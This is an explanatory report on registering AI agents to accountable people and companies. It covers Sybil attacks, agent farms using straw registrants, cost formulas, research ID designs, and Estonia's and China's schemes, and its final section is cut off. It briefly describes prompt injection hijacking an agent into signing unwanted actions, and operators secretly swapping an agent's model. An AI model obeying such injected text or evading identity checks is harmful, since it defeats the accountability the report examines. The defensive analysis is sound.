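# Registering AI agents to verified people and companies, and how agent farms get round it

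## What registering an AI agent means and what it has to prove

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out tasks for someone, such as buying a flight, posting a comment or writing code. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines agents as systems that can decide and act "with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals". Registering an agent means recording which person or company is responsible for it, and giving the agent proof of that record that a stranger can check. These schemes are called "know your agent" (KYA), which means checking which agent is acting, for whom, and with what permission.

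Promoters of agent registration hope that an agent registered to a named person or company will behave well, or that somebody will at least pay when it doesn't. The hard case is the agent farm, which runs many agents or accounts under one controller while making them look independent. A farm's operator may be happy to register, provided the registered names can't be traced back to the operator.

Today a shop or public service often cannot tell who sent an agent, or even that it is dealing with one. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for people who run public services and established businesses, Loosemore (2026) explains that some agents run in a browser on a company's servers and sign their requests, so the service can at least look up the operator. Others work inside the user's own browser or phone app, and the service receives the same cookies, account details and device signals as it would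 from the person. Loosemore advises services to treat a valid login as evidence that someone controls the account, not as proof that a human made the request.

Agent identity is not much clearer inside companies. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, reports that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which programs use as passwords with one another. If six agents share a key, the log shows that the key was used but not which agent used it.

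Honest agents also look like fraud to payment firms, which spent years learning to block purchases made at 3 a.m. from a cloud server with none of the usual signs of a person on the page. An agent running an errand fits the same pattern, as a payments executive points out in *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026). Merchants therefore had a commercial reason to want KYA before any regulator asked for it, because they need to let honest agents through.

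### From "know your customer" to "know your agent"

The name copies "know your customer" (KYC), the legal duty of banks and some other firms to verify who their customers are. The US rule, published in the eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations), requires a bank to have procedures that let it form "a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity of each customer". The FDIC, the federal deposit insurer, says the bank must collect at least a name, an address, an identification number and, for individuals, a date of birth.

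That is less than people tend to assume. In joint guidance published by FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit, regulators warn that an identification programme will not by itself meet a bank's other obligations, such as reporting suspicious activity, so the bank has to keep monitoring the account after it opens.

RNWY's *Know Your Agent* dates the term "know your agent" (KYA) to early 2025 and credits research at MIT along with identity-checking firms. RNWY sells agent identity, so its history of the market deserves some caution, but the term was certainly in use by 26 November 2025, when Dock, another vendor, published its own *Know Your Agent* (2025). In January 2026 the term appeared in the payments and biometrics trade press and in an investor's list of trends for the year. By September it had reached the card networks. Reuters reported that Ant International, Mastercard and Visa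 had begun work on a common KYA framework, which would let each network recognise agents that another had approved while keeping its own risk checks.

Definitions of "know your agent" (KYA) vary. PYMNTS's *The KYA Moment* defines it as establishing which agent is acting, who authorised it and within what limits. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) divides it into five checks, the last of which is recourse, meaning who can pause the agent, revoke its permission, dispute what it did or put it right. Loosemore also includes limits on the action, such as a spending cap, a new request for the customer to confirm and a way to undo, because these still work when an agent presents no evidence. A scheme can therefore be called KYA without providing any recourse.

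Ayers (2026) argues in *AI agents could be worth $236 billion by 2034* that a know-your-agent (KYA) check can be no better than the know-your-customer (KYC) check on the person or company whose name the agent carries, so any weakness in KYC also weakens KYA. This contradicts some of the sales talk for KYA, although Ayers runs the identity firm Socure and has an interest in the argument.

### Identity, authentication, authority and responsibility

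People in this field often use "identity" to mean any of four things. Identifying an agent means saying which agent it is. Authenticating it means testing that claim, usually by checking that the agent holds a secret key that only the real one should hold. Authorising an action means deciding whether the agent may do it. Holding someone responsible means making a person or company bear the consequences of what the agent did.

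Even identifying an agent is harder than it sounds. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) was written after a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. It notes that engineers have been vague about whether an identifier belongs to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. The distinction matters because a million people may use the same shopping agent. One copy may also start a second agent to do part of the job, and the shop then has to decide whose agent that is.

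Flanagan also distinguishes authentication from authorisation. Knowing which software sent a request is of little help in deciding whether to grant it, and a shop can sometimes confirm that an agent has permission to spend $200 without learning whose money it is. This matters for privacy because an agent's requests can reveal a medical condition, a budget and a job search, and an identifier that follows the agent from site to site would let somebody link those details. Industry practice mostly favours identification, and *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) finds that vendors treat "no anonymous agents" as a baseline requirement.

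A pilot that Daly describes shows identification, authentication and authorisation working together. Kinexys, the blockchain unit of J.P. Morgan's payments business, let an agent belonging to the South Korean card company Hyundai Card manage euros in an account in Frankfurt. When the agent asked for a currency trade, Kinexys checked the agent's identity and authority, then compared the request with a mandate Hyundai Card had digitally signed in advance. The bank's own agent could then make the trade, pass it to a human or refuse it.

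Responsibility was the easy part, because Hyundai Card was already a customer with an account and a name. Strangers are harder. Booth and colleagues, at NIST, restrict their planned project to agents inside organisations, and leave "external agents from untrusted sources" for possible later work. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a paper from November, no digital identity framework yet verifies an AI agent or ties what it does to the authority its principal gave it. (The principal is the person or organisation that gave the agent its instructions.)

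### Four links from an action to a sanction

For registration to make anyone answerable, four links have to hold.

1. **Action to credential.** The record of what happened has to point to one credential, a digitally signed statement that a service can check, for example that an agent acts for a given person.
2. **Credential to registrant.** The credential has to lead to the registrant, the real person or company whose name stands behind the agent in the register.
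3. **Registrant to controller.** The registrant has to be, or lead to, the controller: the person or group who in fact directs the agent.
4. **Controller to sanction.** Someone has to be able to impose a cost on the controller, such as a fine, a damages award or a ban that lasts.

In an invented case, a hotel review site admits only registered agents, and one of them posts a false report of bedbugs. The register gives the name Anna Berg. If everything works, the hotel finds Berg, sues her and wins.

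Now suppose Berg's company runs twelve agents for twelve clients on one shared key. Berg is real, directs her own agent and lives in the same city as the hotel, but the link from action to credential fails because nobody can show that her agent wrote the review.

Or the log may be perfect but the register wrong. Suppose the woman who signed up gave a false name and the registrar never checked it. She runs the agent herself and a court could easily reach her, but the hotel doesn't know whom to sue because the agent's credential is registered under the false name.

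In another version, Berg is a student who signed up because a man offered her $50. Her documents are genuine and the credential is hers. The man chooses the targets, and he too lives within reach of the court, but his name isn't in the register. The link from registrant to controller has failed, as it would if a thief copied her credential.

Finally, suppose Berg wrote the instructions herself and admits it. The courts where she lives will not enforce the judgment. The site's only penalty is to delete her registration, and she registers again on another site the next morning.

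The student with the $50 is a straw registrant, a real person who registers something that someone else will control. Straw registrants are a problem for any identity scheme because every document they submit is genuine. A better passport scanner catches forgeries and helps against synthetic identities (invented people assembled from real and false details), but it doesn't help against straw registrants.

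The bank rule has the same gap. Its text, which BankersOnline reproduces, defines the customer as "a person that opens a new account". If the account is for a child, or for a club that is not a legal person, the customer is the individual who opens it. An AI agent is not a legal person either, so a register on the bank model would presumably record whoever filled in the form. Banks have a partial remedy because they must also monitor accounts after they are opened, and weekly payments to the same stranger are a clue. An agent register that checks people only when they register would not have that information.

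### One party, many identities

The four links concern a single agent and its act, but many services also count votes, reviews, applicants or members. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many to gain votes, benefits or influence. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example with agents, in which one operator uses identities A, B and C to report good dealings with its own identity D. D's record then shows three good reports that appear to come from separate customers.

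The standard account is Douceur's *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 Microsoft Research paper about networks of computers that rely on one another. Douceur separates entities, the actual parties, from identities, the names they present. A computer on such a network can't see the other parties. It only receives messages, which can come with any number of names. Douceur asks whether the receiver can ever establish that two names belong to two different parties.

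If the receiver has no trusted authority to ask, it can demand a task that one party could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at once. Douceur proves that an attacker with a thousand times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can still pass as at least a thousand participants, because the test must be easy enough for the weakest to pass. Douceur also proves that the attacker can pass as an unlimited number of participants unless the receiver tests every identity at the same moment, because one machine can solve the puzzle for each name in turn.

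Letting accepted members vouch for newcomers does not keep out false identities. If admission takes five vouchers, five colluding members can admit as many invented newcomers as they like. If members test newcomers at different times, even a lone attacker with a single weak machine can show a different name to each group of five, so that 100 honest members can end up vouching for 20 false identities. Douceur concludes that only a central authority prevents the attack, unless all parties have nearly equal resources and everyone tests everyone at the same time, conditions that no large system meets.

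This is the best theoretical argument for registering agents, and it applies more strongly to them than to the computers of 2002 because an operator can copy an agent at almost no cost. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) adds that no current standard guarantees that a system can count agents as distinct parties.

The authority must still make sure that each entity gets exactly one identity. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offers no method for this, and that in practice somebody has to do it by hand or in person. KYC does not quite achieve it either. A registrar who checks passports can ensure one registration per legal person, but for agents, Douceur's entity is the controller, who can use fifty straw registrants to obtain fifty valid registrations in different people's names.

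### What an agent farm pays for identities

A registrar that cannot guarantee one identity per controller can still make extra identities expensive, which may make an attack unprofitable. Margolin and Levine argue in *Quantifying resistance to the Sybil attack* that an attack is worthwhile only when the value of the goal, divided by the cost of identities, exceeds a critical value that differs between applications.

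A simple formula gives the cost side. Suppose an operator wants to keep *n* agents running, the register allows at most *k* agents per identity, an identity costs *p*, and an identity lasts *L* days on average before someone removes it. The operator needs *n*/*k* identities at any time and has to replace one in every *L* of them each day, so identities cost about

(*n*/*k*) × (*p*/*L*) a day.

In an invented example, an operator runs 1,000 agents, with ten registered to each identity. Each identity costs $20 and lasts 50 days on average. The operator pays $2,000 for the first 100 identities, then replaces two a day for $40, or four cents per agent. The farm makes money if each agent earns more than that per day above its running costs.

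A registrar could raise the bill to $400 a day in three ways: allow one agent per identity, find and remove bad identities in five days, or increase the price to $200. These have the same effect in the formula but affect honest users differently. Everyone who registers would pay the $200 price. A cap of one agent wouldn't affect a person with one agent, but a company with forty would object. Faster removal hurts honest users only when the registrar removes them by mistake.

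Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, work out the effect of sharing more carefully. In their simplest model, a party that sets up *g* identities with a resource that costs *K* and supports up to *m* of them pays

*K*⌈*g*/*m*⌉ + *gc*,

where the brackets mean rounding up and *c* is a cost that each identity incurs separately. Put an agent in the place of their identity and a registration in the place of their resource, and *K* and *m* play the parts of *p* and *k*. With *K* at $20, *m* at ten and *c* at $1, someone with a single agent pays $21 while a farm pays $3 per agent, a ratio of seven. Double *K* and the figures become $41 and $5, a ratio of 8.2, so the dearer registration has widened the farm's relative advantage. Raising *c* narrows it.

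Maleki and colleagues also give a real example, the anonymity network Tor, which limits how many relays (the servers that pass traffic along) anyone may run from one network address. They calculate that raising the limit from two to eight cut the cost of taking over a quarter of one class of Tor directory servers by 8% to 72%, depending on how much an address costs relative to a relay. Their model covers a single moment, so it leaves out the reuse and replacement of identities over time, which *L* adds.

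Each variable in the daily formula leaves something out. The count *n* ignores how useful each agent is and what it costs to run, though a farm may get more from ten persuasive accounts than from a thousand dull ones. The cap *k* works only if the registrar can recognise someone who has registered before. If three registers never compare records, one person can get an allowance from each.

The price *p* is the easiest figure to measure. *The Price of Forgery*, a paper posted to an Ethereum research forum, proposes rating every method of verifying humans by the dollar cost of forging an identity it will accept. Market prices can be very low; phone-verified Google accounts sold for as little as 8.5 cents in the 2013–14 data that Maleki and colleagues use. But a flat *p* leaves out bulk discounts, the risk of prison, and the point at which an operator runs out of willing students.

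*L* depends on what the operator does. A farm that behaves quietly for months keeps its identities longer, while running ten agents on one identity gives a moderator ten chances to notice something. The average also assumes that removal costs the operator only a replacement fee. That is realistic where a bad reputation is the only penalty. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) argues that when an agent's operator can cheaply start again under a new identity, the loss of reputation may not discipline anyone. The assumption is wrong where many identities are removed together. If an investigator traces the payments from one straw registrant back to the operator, all 100 identities can be removed in an afternoon, and the operator may be taken to court as well as having to pay $2,000 for new ones.

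## Agent IDs and identity binding: the research proposals

A registrar can't charge for identities or remove bad ones until someone settles Flanagan's question of whether an identity belongs to a piece of software or to one running copy. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) chose the running copy in *IDs for AI Systems*, and much of the later research starts from their paper.

### One ID for each running agent

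In this research, an instance is a running copy of an AI system, which corresponds roughly to one user's chat session. Pressing "new chat" or regenerating an answer starts another instance. An ID for the whole model would be much less useful, because sessions that share a model can behave very differently. One user may have given harmful instructions, and an attacker may have hijacked another user's session. Similarly, a tail number identifies one aircraft, but an inspector can also use it to look up what is known about that type of aircraft.

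An ID in this proposal has an identifier (a unique string) and attributes, which are anything people dealing with the agent might need to know. Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest starting with three attributes: the system card (the developer's published account of a system's tests and limits), a database of past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created this one or that it created.

The ID leads first to the deployer, the company that runs the AI system for its users, because it doesn't list the user's name. To find the account holder, an investigator would need the deployer's records and perhaps a warrant. Chan and colleagues think the ID may need to include the user's name only when the stakes are high, for instance if a company's agent operates critical infrastructure.

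The deployer would also issue the IDs, since it can see when a user opens a new session. An attacker could alter an ID on its way to a shop, forge one in the deployer's name, or attach a genuine one to a different agent. Ordinary web encryption prevents alteration, and a digital signature exposes forgery. Reuse is harder to stop because the deployer has to bind the ID cryptographically to everything the agent sends. Even then, the information in the ID may be wrong. Chan and colleagues point out that by April 2024 OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the model's system card.

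Chan and colleagues expect agents to carry IDs because the services they deal with will ask for them. A bank could require an ID for large transfers, and a website could slow down agents that have none. Their precedent is HTTPS, the secure form of web address, which no central authority enforced but which became normal after browsers began warning people about sites without it. They recommend only limited experiments, and they want services to keep admitting agents without IDs. An agent farm could then skip registration and accept slower service.

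Their best example for accountability is a phone scam. A user tells an agent to run the scam, and the agent creates sub-agents with several different deployers to make the calls. The telephone company records the sub-agent's ID with each call. When victims complain, the police take those IDs to the deployers and follow the links from child to parent until they reach the original agent and its user.

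Chan and colleagues acknowledge that IDs might only save time here, since the police could probably have traced the callers' internet addresses instead. The scammer could avoid IDs by choosing deployers that don't issue them or by running a model on private hardware. Even with a cooperative deployer, a user can break the link between parent and child by manually copying the text of one session into another.

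They also admit that people can lend IDs, but expect users to hesitate because a borrower could ruin the ID's reputation. That risk might deter someone who uses the same agent every day, but a straw registrant signs up for the money and has no reputation to protect. A stolen ID can also incriminate the wrong person, so they advise investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

This design mainly strengthens one of the four links, from action to credential. It connects the credential to a registrant only as far as the deployer's customer file does, and that file may contain a verified name or just an email address.

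### Binding an agent to a legal identity

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separates three tools that the earlier paper had largely combined. Identity binding means verifying a legal identity and linking it to an agent or its actions. Certification means making verifiable and revocable claims about the agent, such as which tools it can use or how it handles confidential data. The agent ID identifies the instance and can include the results of the other two.

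The separation is useful because a service may need only one of the two. A company negotiating a merger might already know whose agent it is dealing with, but care that the agent deletes secrets afterwards. A telephone company might want to know who is responsible for a caller, but not how the agent works. More than one party can also be bound to the same agent, such as the employee who uses it, the manager who reviews its work and an insurer that has agreed to cover it.

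Binding an agent to someone does not require publishing their name. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it for legal action, much as internet providers disclose customers' identities in criminal investigations. Or the agent could prove only that some real person is responsible for it. Chan and colleagues want this protection because losing anonymity can expose people to harassment and discourage whistleblowers. However, the intermediary's files become worth stealing, and Chan and colleagues leave open who should be able to request a name and on what grounds.

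Website privacy seals show how certification can fail. TRUSTe, later renamed TrustArc, sold these seals and often didn't carry out the checks it claimed to make. Chan and colleagues cite research by Edelman, who found in 2009 that sites with the seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. Businesses that customers would otherwise avoid gain the most from a seal, so a careless certifier attracts untrustworthy applicants. An agent registrar paid for each registration would also be tempted to skip checks.

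Identity binding completes the link from credential to registrant, which the 2024 design left half finished. It still relies on the assumption that the person who passes the identity check also directs the agent.

### Following one booking

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of what the parties would exchange. It extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols that let people sign in to one website with an account from another, or give a calendar app access to their flight details. The company that vouches for the login, such as Google, is called an OpenID provider. Payment companies have since built commercial standards on similar ideas.

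Suppose Marta wants an agent to book two nights in Lisbon for no more than €400.

1. Marta logs in to her provider, which issues a user ID token. This is the same digitally signed record that websites already use for ordinary logins.
2. She registers her agent with the provider and it receives an agent-ID token, containing an identifier and perhaps a description of what the agent can do. Her AI company could handle this step in the background.
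3. Marta types her limits in plain language. An AI model turns them into rules that ordinary software can enforce: two named booking sites, one payment of up to €400, nothing after Friday.
4. She checks the rules and signs a delegation token, which contains them and refers to the other two tokens.
5. The agent finds a room for €380 and presents its credentials. The booking site confirms with the provider that they are valid, compares the price with the limit and charges a card that Marta has stored there, so the agent never handles the card number.
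6. The site records the booking against the agent's identifier. If the agent had tried to spend €450, the site would have refused.

If the booking site enforces Marta's €400 limit, the limit holds even when the agent goes wrong. Telling the agent to stay under €400 is less reliable, because agents misread instructions and a malicious web page can contain hidden text that changes what an agent does, an attack called prompt injection. South and colleagues acknowledge that relying on the site makes it a point of failure, and that people who see too many approval requests start granting them without reading them. Marta may also miss an error in the translated rules.

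The log provides a strong link from the booking to the credential. The link from the credential to Marta depends on her provider, because South and colleagues allow it to rest on anything from an email account to a stronger digital identity. If it rests only on an email account, the hotel learns just that whoever controls the account approved the booking. The provider learns a lot about Marta because it can see which services her agent visits.

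South and colleagues also connect their design to the law of agency, which decides when one person is bound by what another does on their behalf. Under apparent authority, a principal can be liable for acts that an outsider reasonably believed the agent had permission to perform. A signed delegation gives the outsider firmer evidence of that permission than appearances do. The paper discusses a case in which Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its website chatbot had told a customer, and lost. Nobody needed a register to connect that chatbot to the airline, because it was on the airline's own site.

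Suppose Marta also needs a taxi from the airport. Her agent asks a transport company's agent to arrange one and passes on her limits. In the design by South and colleagues, the two agents first check each other's credentials through their providers. The transport agent then sends back its own structured interpretation of the limits, such as one taxi on Thursday for up to €30. Either Marta or her agent approves it, and the record still leads back to Marta.

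The transport agent then passes the job to a dispatch agent at a third company, which orders a limousine for €120. The driver's firm has a valid credential from the dispatch agent but has probably never heard of Marta.

### Chains of sub-agents

*AI Identity*, a 2026 review of agent standards, finds that current systems work well when a user delegates to a single agent. In one such system, a token names the user and the agent separately, so a service can see both. By the third or fourth handover, however, no deployed protocol can show who authorised what. A limousine firm that receives an order through such a chain of agents cannot verify which person authorised it.

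Engineers agree that an agent should be able to pass on all or part of the authority it received, but never more. They call this scope attenuation. Marta's €30 could be reduced to €20 on the way to the dispatcher, but not raised to €120. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of the login protocol, requires this. Services must validate the entire chain of delegations and may limit its length.

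*AI Identity* gives two reasons why this is hard to enforce. No widely used token format carries the whole chain in a form that others can verify. Services also lack a common vocabulary for permissions, so the limousine firm's software can't determine whether "book ground transport" is narrower than "arrange airport transfer". Each company also keeps its own logs in its own format, so the evidence is scattered. In a 2026 survey by the software company Gravitee that the review cites, only 24.4% of organisations reported full visibility into how their agents communicate with one another.

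A complete chain of signatures would establish that Marta approved €30 and that the transport company chose the dispatcher, but not who owes the other €90. *AI Identity* calls allocating responsibility among several principals an unsolved problem and finds no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous agents. Kolt (2026), who also worked on the 2024 ID proposal, draws on the law and economics of human agents. Kolt argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual ways of keeping human agents honest, might not be effective for AI agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale.

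The confusion over Marta's limousine was accidental, but an agent farm could benefit from the same confusion. Every extra company between the operator and the act adds another set of records that an investigator has to obtain, possibly in another country.

Problems also arise without any chain. *AI Identity* describes how one party can run hundreds of copies of an agent on a single credential, so that a voting or reputation system counts each copy as a separate participant. Tying the credential to secure hardware makes this more expensive, but an operator can buy more machines. An attacker can also use prompt injection to take control of an agent while every credential stays valid. The registrant then no longer controls the agent, despite having done nothing wrong.

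Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, add that an operator can register an agent, let it earn a good reputation and then secretly replace its model. As a defence, they propose comparing the agent's behaviour with what its declared model should produce. They assume that an attacker can register valid identifiers at negligible cost, so a registrar would have to rely on caps and quick removal. Their framework also binds each agent to an accountable human, but a straw registrant could fill that role.

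*AI Identity* warns that when a company blocks every agent without an approved credential, employees move legitimate agents to channels that nobody logs. Small firms and hobbyists face the same problem on a larger scale, because they can't afford the systems big companies use to manage credentials. A strict register can therefore exclude many honest agents while admitting a farm that has the money to comply.

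### The legal case for a public register

Courts would have to decide who owes the €90. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University has made the fullest legal argument for registering agents. Hadfield (2024) had already warned of the danger in a Fortune commentary titled *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents casually wreaking economic havoc*.

*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) starts with what a claimant needs to bring a lawsuit: a defendant, a court with power over that defendant, and an address for delivering the legal papers. People have a legal name and a home address, and companies must register a name, an address and someone authorised to receive papers, but an AI agent has none of these.

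Hadfield borrows an example from Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, in which someone gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail platform. The agent might sign contracts with suppliers, rent warehouse space, hire people and set prices. If it fails to pay a supplier, Hadfield calls it "glib" to answer that the user is liable, because the supplier has no way of finding out who the user is.

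Registration would give the supplier a name and address. Hadfield wants the law to require registration, and to penalise businesses that deal with an agent without checking it, as the law penalises employers who don't check whether a new worker has the right to work. The agent's customers and suppliers would then do most of the policing. The government could also bar law-abiding businesses from dealing with an agent by revoking its registration, though the agent could go on running.

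Hadfield thinks private registers can't do all of this because they can only manage relations between their own members and the parties to a transaction. To take an invented example, a pedestrian knocked down by an agent's delivery robot hasn't agreed to anyone's terms of service.

This is the only design that works out in detail how to get from controller to sanction, but it depends on the company analogy. Hadfield counts it as an advantage of company registers that a claimant can sue the company without tracking down its owners. That helps only if the company has money, because a claimant against an empty shell still has to look for the controller. Hadfield accepts that agents with legal personality would need assets or insurance to pay claims. Werbach's *Agents, Inc* proposes a similar bargain, in which registration is rewarded with limited liability but courts can "pierce the veil" to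 reach the people behind the agent.

The duty to check also suits some activities better than others. A supplier signing a contract has good reason to ask who the other party is. A forum that receives a thousand comments may not know that any came from agents, and it isn't clear that publishing an agent's comment counts as transacting with the agent.

A workshop of 25 people in August 2026 brought Hadfield's ideas together with those of the engineers. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe the resulting design, in which each agent registers with a third party and receives a pseudonymous identifier that works like a number plate. Strangers can see that a responsible person exists, and the registry can trace who it is. A separate profile lists the agent's underlying models, principal and permissions. A neutral party could hold sensitive details and release them only through due legal process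 if the agent causes harm.

The workshop design is less strict than Hadfield's own proposal. It needs no new law, and businesses may ignore the identifier, so revoking a registration would have an effect only at businesses that choose to check. The identifiers are also "pairwise", which in login systems means that the same party has a different identifier at each service. This stops shops from combining their records on Marta, but it would also stop two review sites from noticing that their most active contributors belong to one person. Only the registry could notice this, and only if that person had registered all of those agents with it.

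Evidence that any of these designs works is thin. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reviewed verifiable agent identities, instance IDs and permission systems that keep logs in the second update to the *International AI Safety Report*, and judged it too early to say whether they would prove effective or practical at scale. They listed cost, integration with existing systems and resistance to circumvention as open problems. Nine months later, Hadfield and colleagues still called the efforts "early-stage". They also mentioned that the agents behind a recent cyberattack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, were eventually traced to OpenAI, which supports the 2024 concession that investigators can sometimes manage without IDs.

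The best operational evidence in *AI Identity* comes from the payments company Block, which uses a full set of the new credential standards in production. Block's experience suggests that the standards can link an action to a credential, but it doesn't show how well they work when an operator has a reason to hide.

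## State registers: Estonia's agent code and China's agent identity standard

Hadfield wants the law to require registration. Unlike a private registrar, a government already keeps a record of who its residents are, and its courts have jurisdiction over most of them. Estonia and China both announced identity schemes for agents in June 2026, nine days apart. Estonia started from the person whose name an agent uses, while China started from the technical problem of getting agents built by different companies to work together.

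### Estonia's agent code

Every Estonian resident has a personal identification code, and people use state-backed digital identities to log in to public services and sign documents. In June, the Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026) announced that Prime Minister Kristen Michal had backed a proposal to extend this to software with "AI ID codes". The proposal came from Eesti.ai, an advisory board set up on Michal's initiative. Each agent would have limited powers set by its user, such as viewing data without changing it, preparing a document, drawing up a payment, or acting only up to a fixed sum.

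ComplexDiscovery's *Estonia aims to be first to give AI agents official digital IDs* explains that an assistant filing a tax return often has to act as the user, which can mean taking over that person's passwords, accounts and full range of rights. Under the June plan, the user would instead delegate a small part of those rights and could take it back. Michal called the result "an AI personal identification code" in a post that ERR News reproduced in *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026).

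Liina Vahtras, the economy and industry minister, became the plan's main advocate. Vahtras used to run e-Residency, the programme that gives foreigners an Estonian digital identity. In September, *Before we power businesses with AI agents* (Vahtras, 2026) presented a registration framework as a way to close an "accountability gap".

The draft law that followed in October was much narrower than the June plan. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), which relays reporting by the public broadcaster ERR, describes an "agent code" that a shared register would link to a person, so that authorities could check on whose behalf an agent was acting. The ministry had first planned to let people and companies each register several agents. The draft allowed only individuals to register, with one agent each, and the government would see how that worked before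 going further.

Other parts of government had only 12 days to approve the draft, according to *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026) in the Russian-language business newspaper Деловые ведомости. Practitioners, state agencies and lawyers had criticised it by the middle of the month. By the deadline, no ministry had approved it, and the State Chancellery was the only government body that had.

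The most damaging criticism came from Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital government and so was unlikely to be hostile to digital identity. It sent 11 pages of comments calling the draft incomplete, contradictory and badly prepared, and warned that it could be dangerous if adopted as written. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Kratt Nation paper puts the AI agent’s leash in the receiving system*, the data protection regulator questioned what an entry in the register could prove.

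Estonia's cabinet approved the agent code bill on 12 November. According to Teige's *Estonia's Code for AI* (2026), the bill would amend the Public Information Act to let people register an agent code. *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (Деловые ведомости, 2026) reports that supporters called it a bold step and critics called it a PR stunt. The Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, must still pass the bill. Elections are due in March 2027, and unfinished bills lapse when a new Riigikogu takes over.

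### What a register entry would prove

Suppose Jaan logs in with his Estonian ID card and registers a code for his agent. The entry is good evidence that the code belongs to him. It links the code to its registrant more reliably than most private schemes can, since registering with an email address doesn't prove that Jaan exists.

But the code is only a number, and any program that has it can put it in a message. Estonia's personal identification codes have the same limitation. They aren't secret, and nobody treats knowing Jaan's code as proof of being Jaan. Jaan proves who he is with his ID card, which holds secret keys. He enters one PIN to log in and another to sign.

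Arne Ansper, a development manager at Cybernetica, told ERR that an agent would need both strong authentication and a signature, at a level comparable to an ID card or its phone-based equivalents, Mobile-ID and Smart-ID. Without strong authentication, the tax office can't tell whether a request carrying Jaan's agent code came from his agent or from a thief's program. A signature matters even if the request was genuine. If Jaan later insists that his agent claimed a deduction of €300 and the file lists €3,000, nobody can show without a signature that the file still contains what the agent sent.

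Ansper also warned that the code could make people less safe. If an agent has weaker security than an ID card and its user gives it broad authority, an attacker who can't get past the card will go after the agent, which can do the same things.

Giving the agent its own secret key would solve only part of this problem. Jaan's card signs only after he types his PIN, but an agent that works while he sleeps must be able to sign without him. Prompt injection could then make it sign something he never wanted, and the signature would be valid.

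Vahtras said the codes would not give agents identities of their own, but would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name. This is a fair description of the October draft, but it is hard to reconcile with the government's promise of "digital identities for AI agents" in the title of its June announcement. This aim also lowers the standard the register has to meet, because a label can be useful without being a secure credential. If Jaan's agent marks its requests, the tax office can keep a separate log of them, or ask Jaan to confirm anything unusual.

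The label works only when the agent uses it. An agent inside Jaan's browser can act through his own login, and the tax office then sees Jaan, so a missing code doesn't show that a person sent the request. A code may suggest that software sent it, but Jaan could file a false return himself, attach the code and blame the agent. A register entry can't by itself guarantee any of the bill's aims, which according to Деловые ведомости are to make clear whether a person or an agent acted, and to ensure that an agent's actions are safe, controllable and tied to a specific person.

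Vahtras points out that people already let agents look for cheap flights, buy tickets and choose seats, and may give them their credit card details to do it. Registering the agent doesn't remove the risk, because the agent still has the card number. The design by South and colleagues addresses this by keeping the number from the agent.

A second Estonian project is working on the missing parts. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Reason Reserve / Aruait* describes a €1 million programme that runs from May 2026 to April 2028. It covers how a public body checks whom an agent represents and what the agent may do, while the AI identity plan covers how a person grants that authority. The project separates three kinds of permission that a simple register would not distinguish. Permission to read Jaan's records should not imply permission to change them, and permission to submit an application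 doesn't settle whether Jaan must sign it himself.

Jaan's agent might fetch the drawings for a building permit and fill in the form, but the permit system would go no further until Jaan had reviewed the application and signed with his card. The system would enforce this even if the agent had misread its instructions. An Estonian working group reached a similar view in the Kratt Nation paper, named after a servant in Estonian folklore that its master builds out of household objects. According to ComplexDiscovery, the group argues that an agent's limits belong in the systems that receive its actions. This also helps accountability, because the receiving system can keep its own record and an investigator need not rely on logs from whoever ran the agent.

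Reason Reserve plans to test these ideas in one selected service before its architecture is final. If the register opens before that work ends, Estonians may be able to register agents that few public services can check.

The agent code's limit of one agent per person would hinder agent farms, although nobody designed it for that purpose. In the earlier example, such a limit raised the operator's bill from $40 to $400 a day. The operator would also need 1,000 willing people to start instead of 100, which is a serious obstacle in a country of about 1.4 million.

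The limit has two weaknesses. First, Flanagan's question applies here too. If "one agent" means one piece of software, Jaan could run 500 copies of it under a single code, and the cap would barely restrict him. Second, the bill lets people register agents but doesn't stop them from using unregistered ones, so a farm would need codes only for services that required them. The cut that made the scheme harder to abuse also left out companies, which are more likely than Jaan to need dozens of agents and to have money when someone sues.

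### China's agent identity standard

On 26 June 2026 China's State Administration for Market Regulation released a national standard called "Artificial Intelligence Agent Interconnection". *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) reports that it is the country's first on how agents connect to one another. Its seven parts range from the overall architecture to details such as how to establish identity codes and how agents use tools. State television described the aim as a "closed-loop system" with unified identity management for all AI agents.

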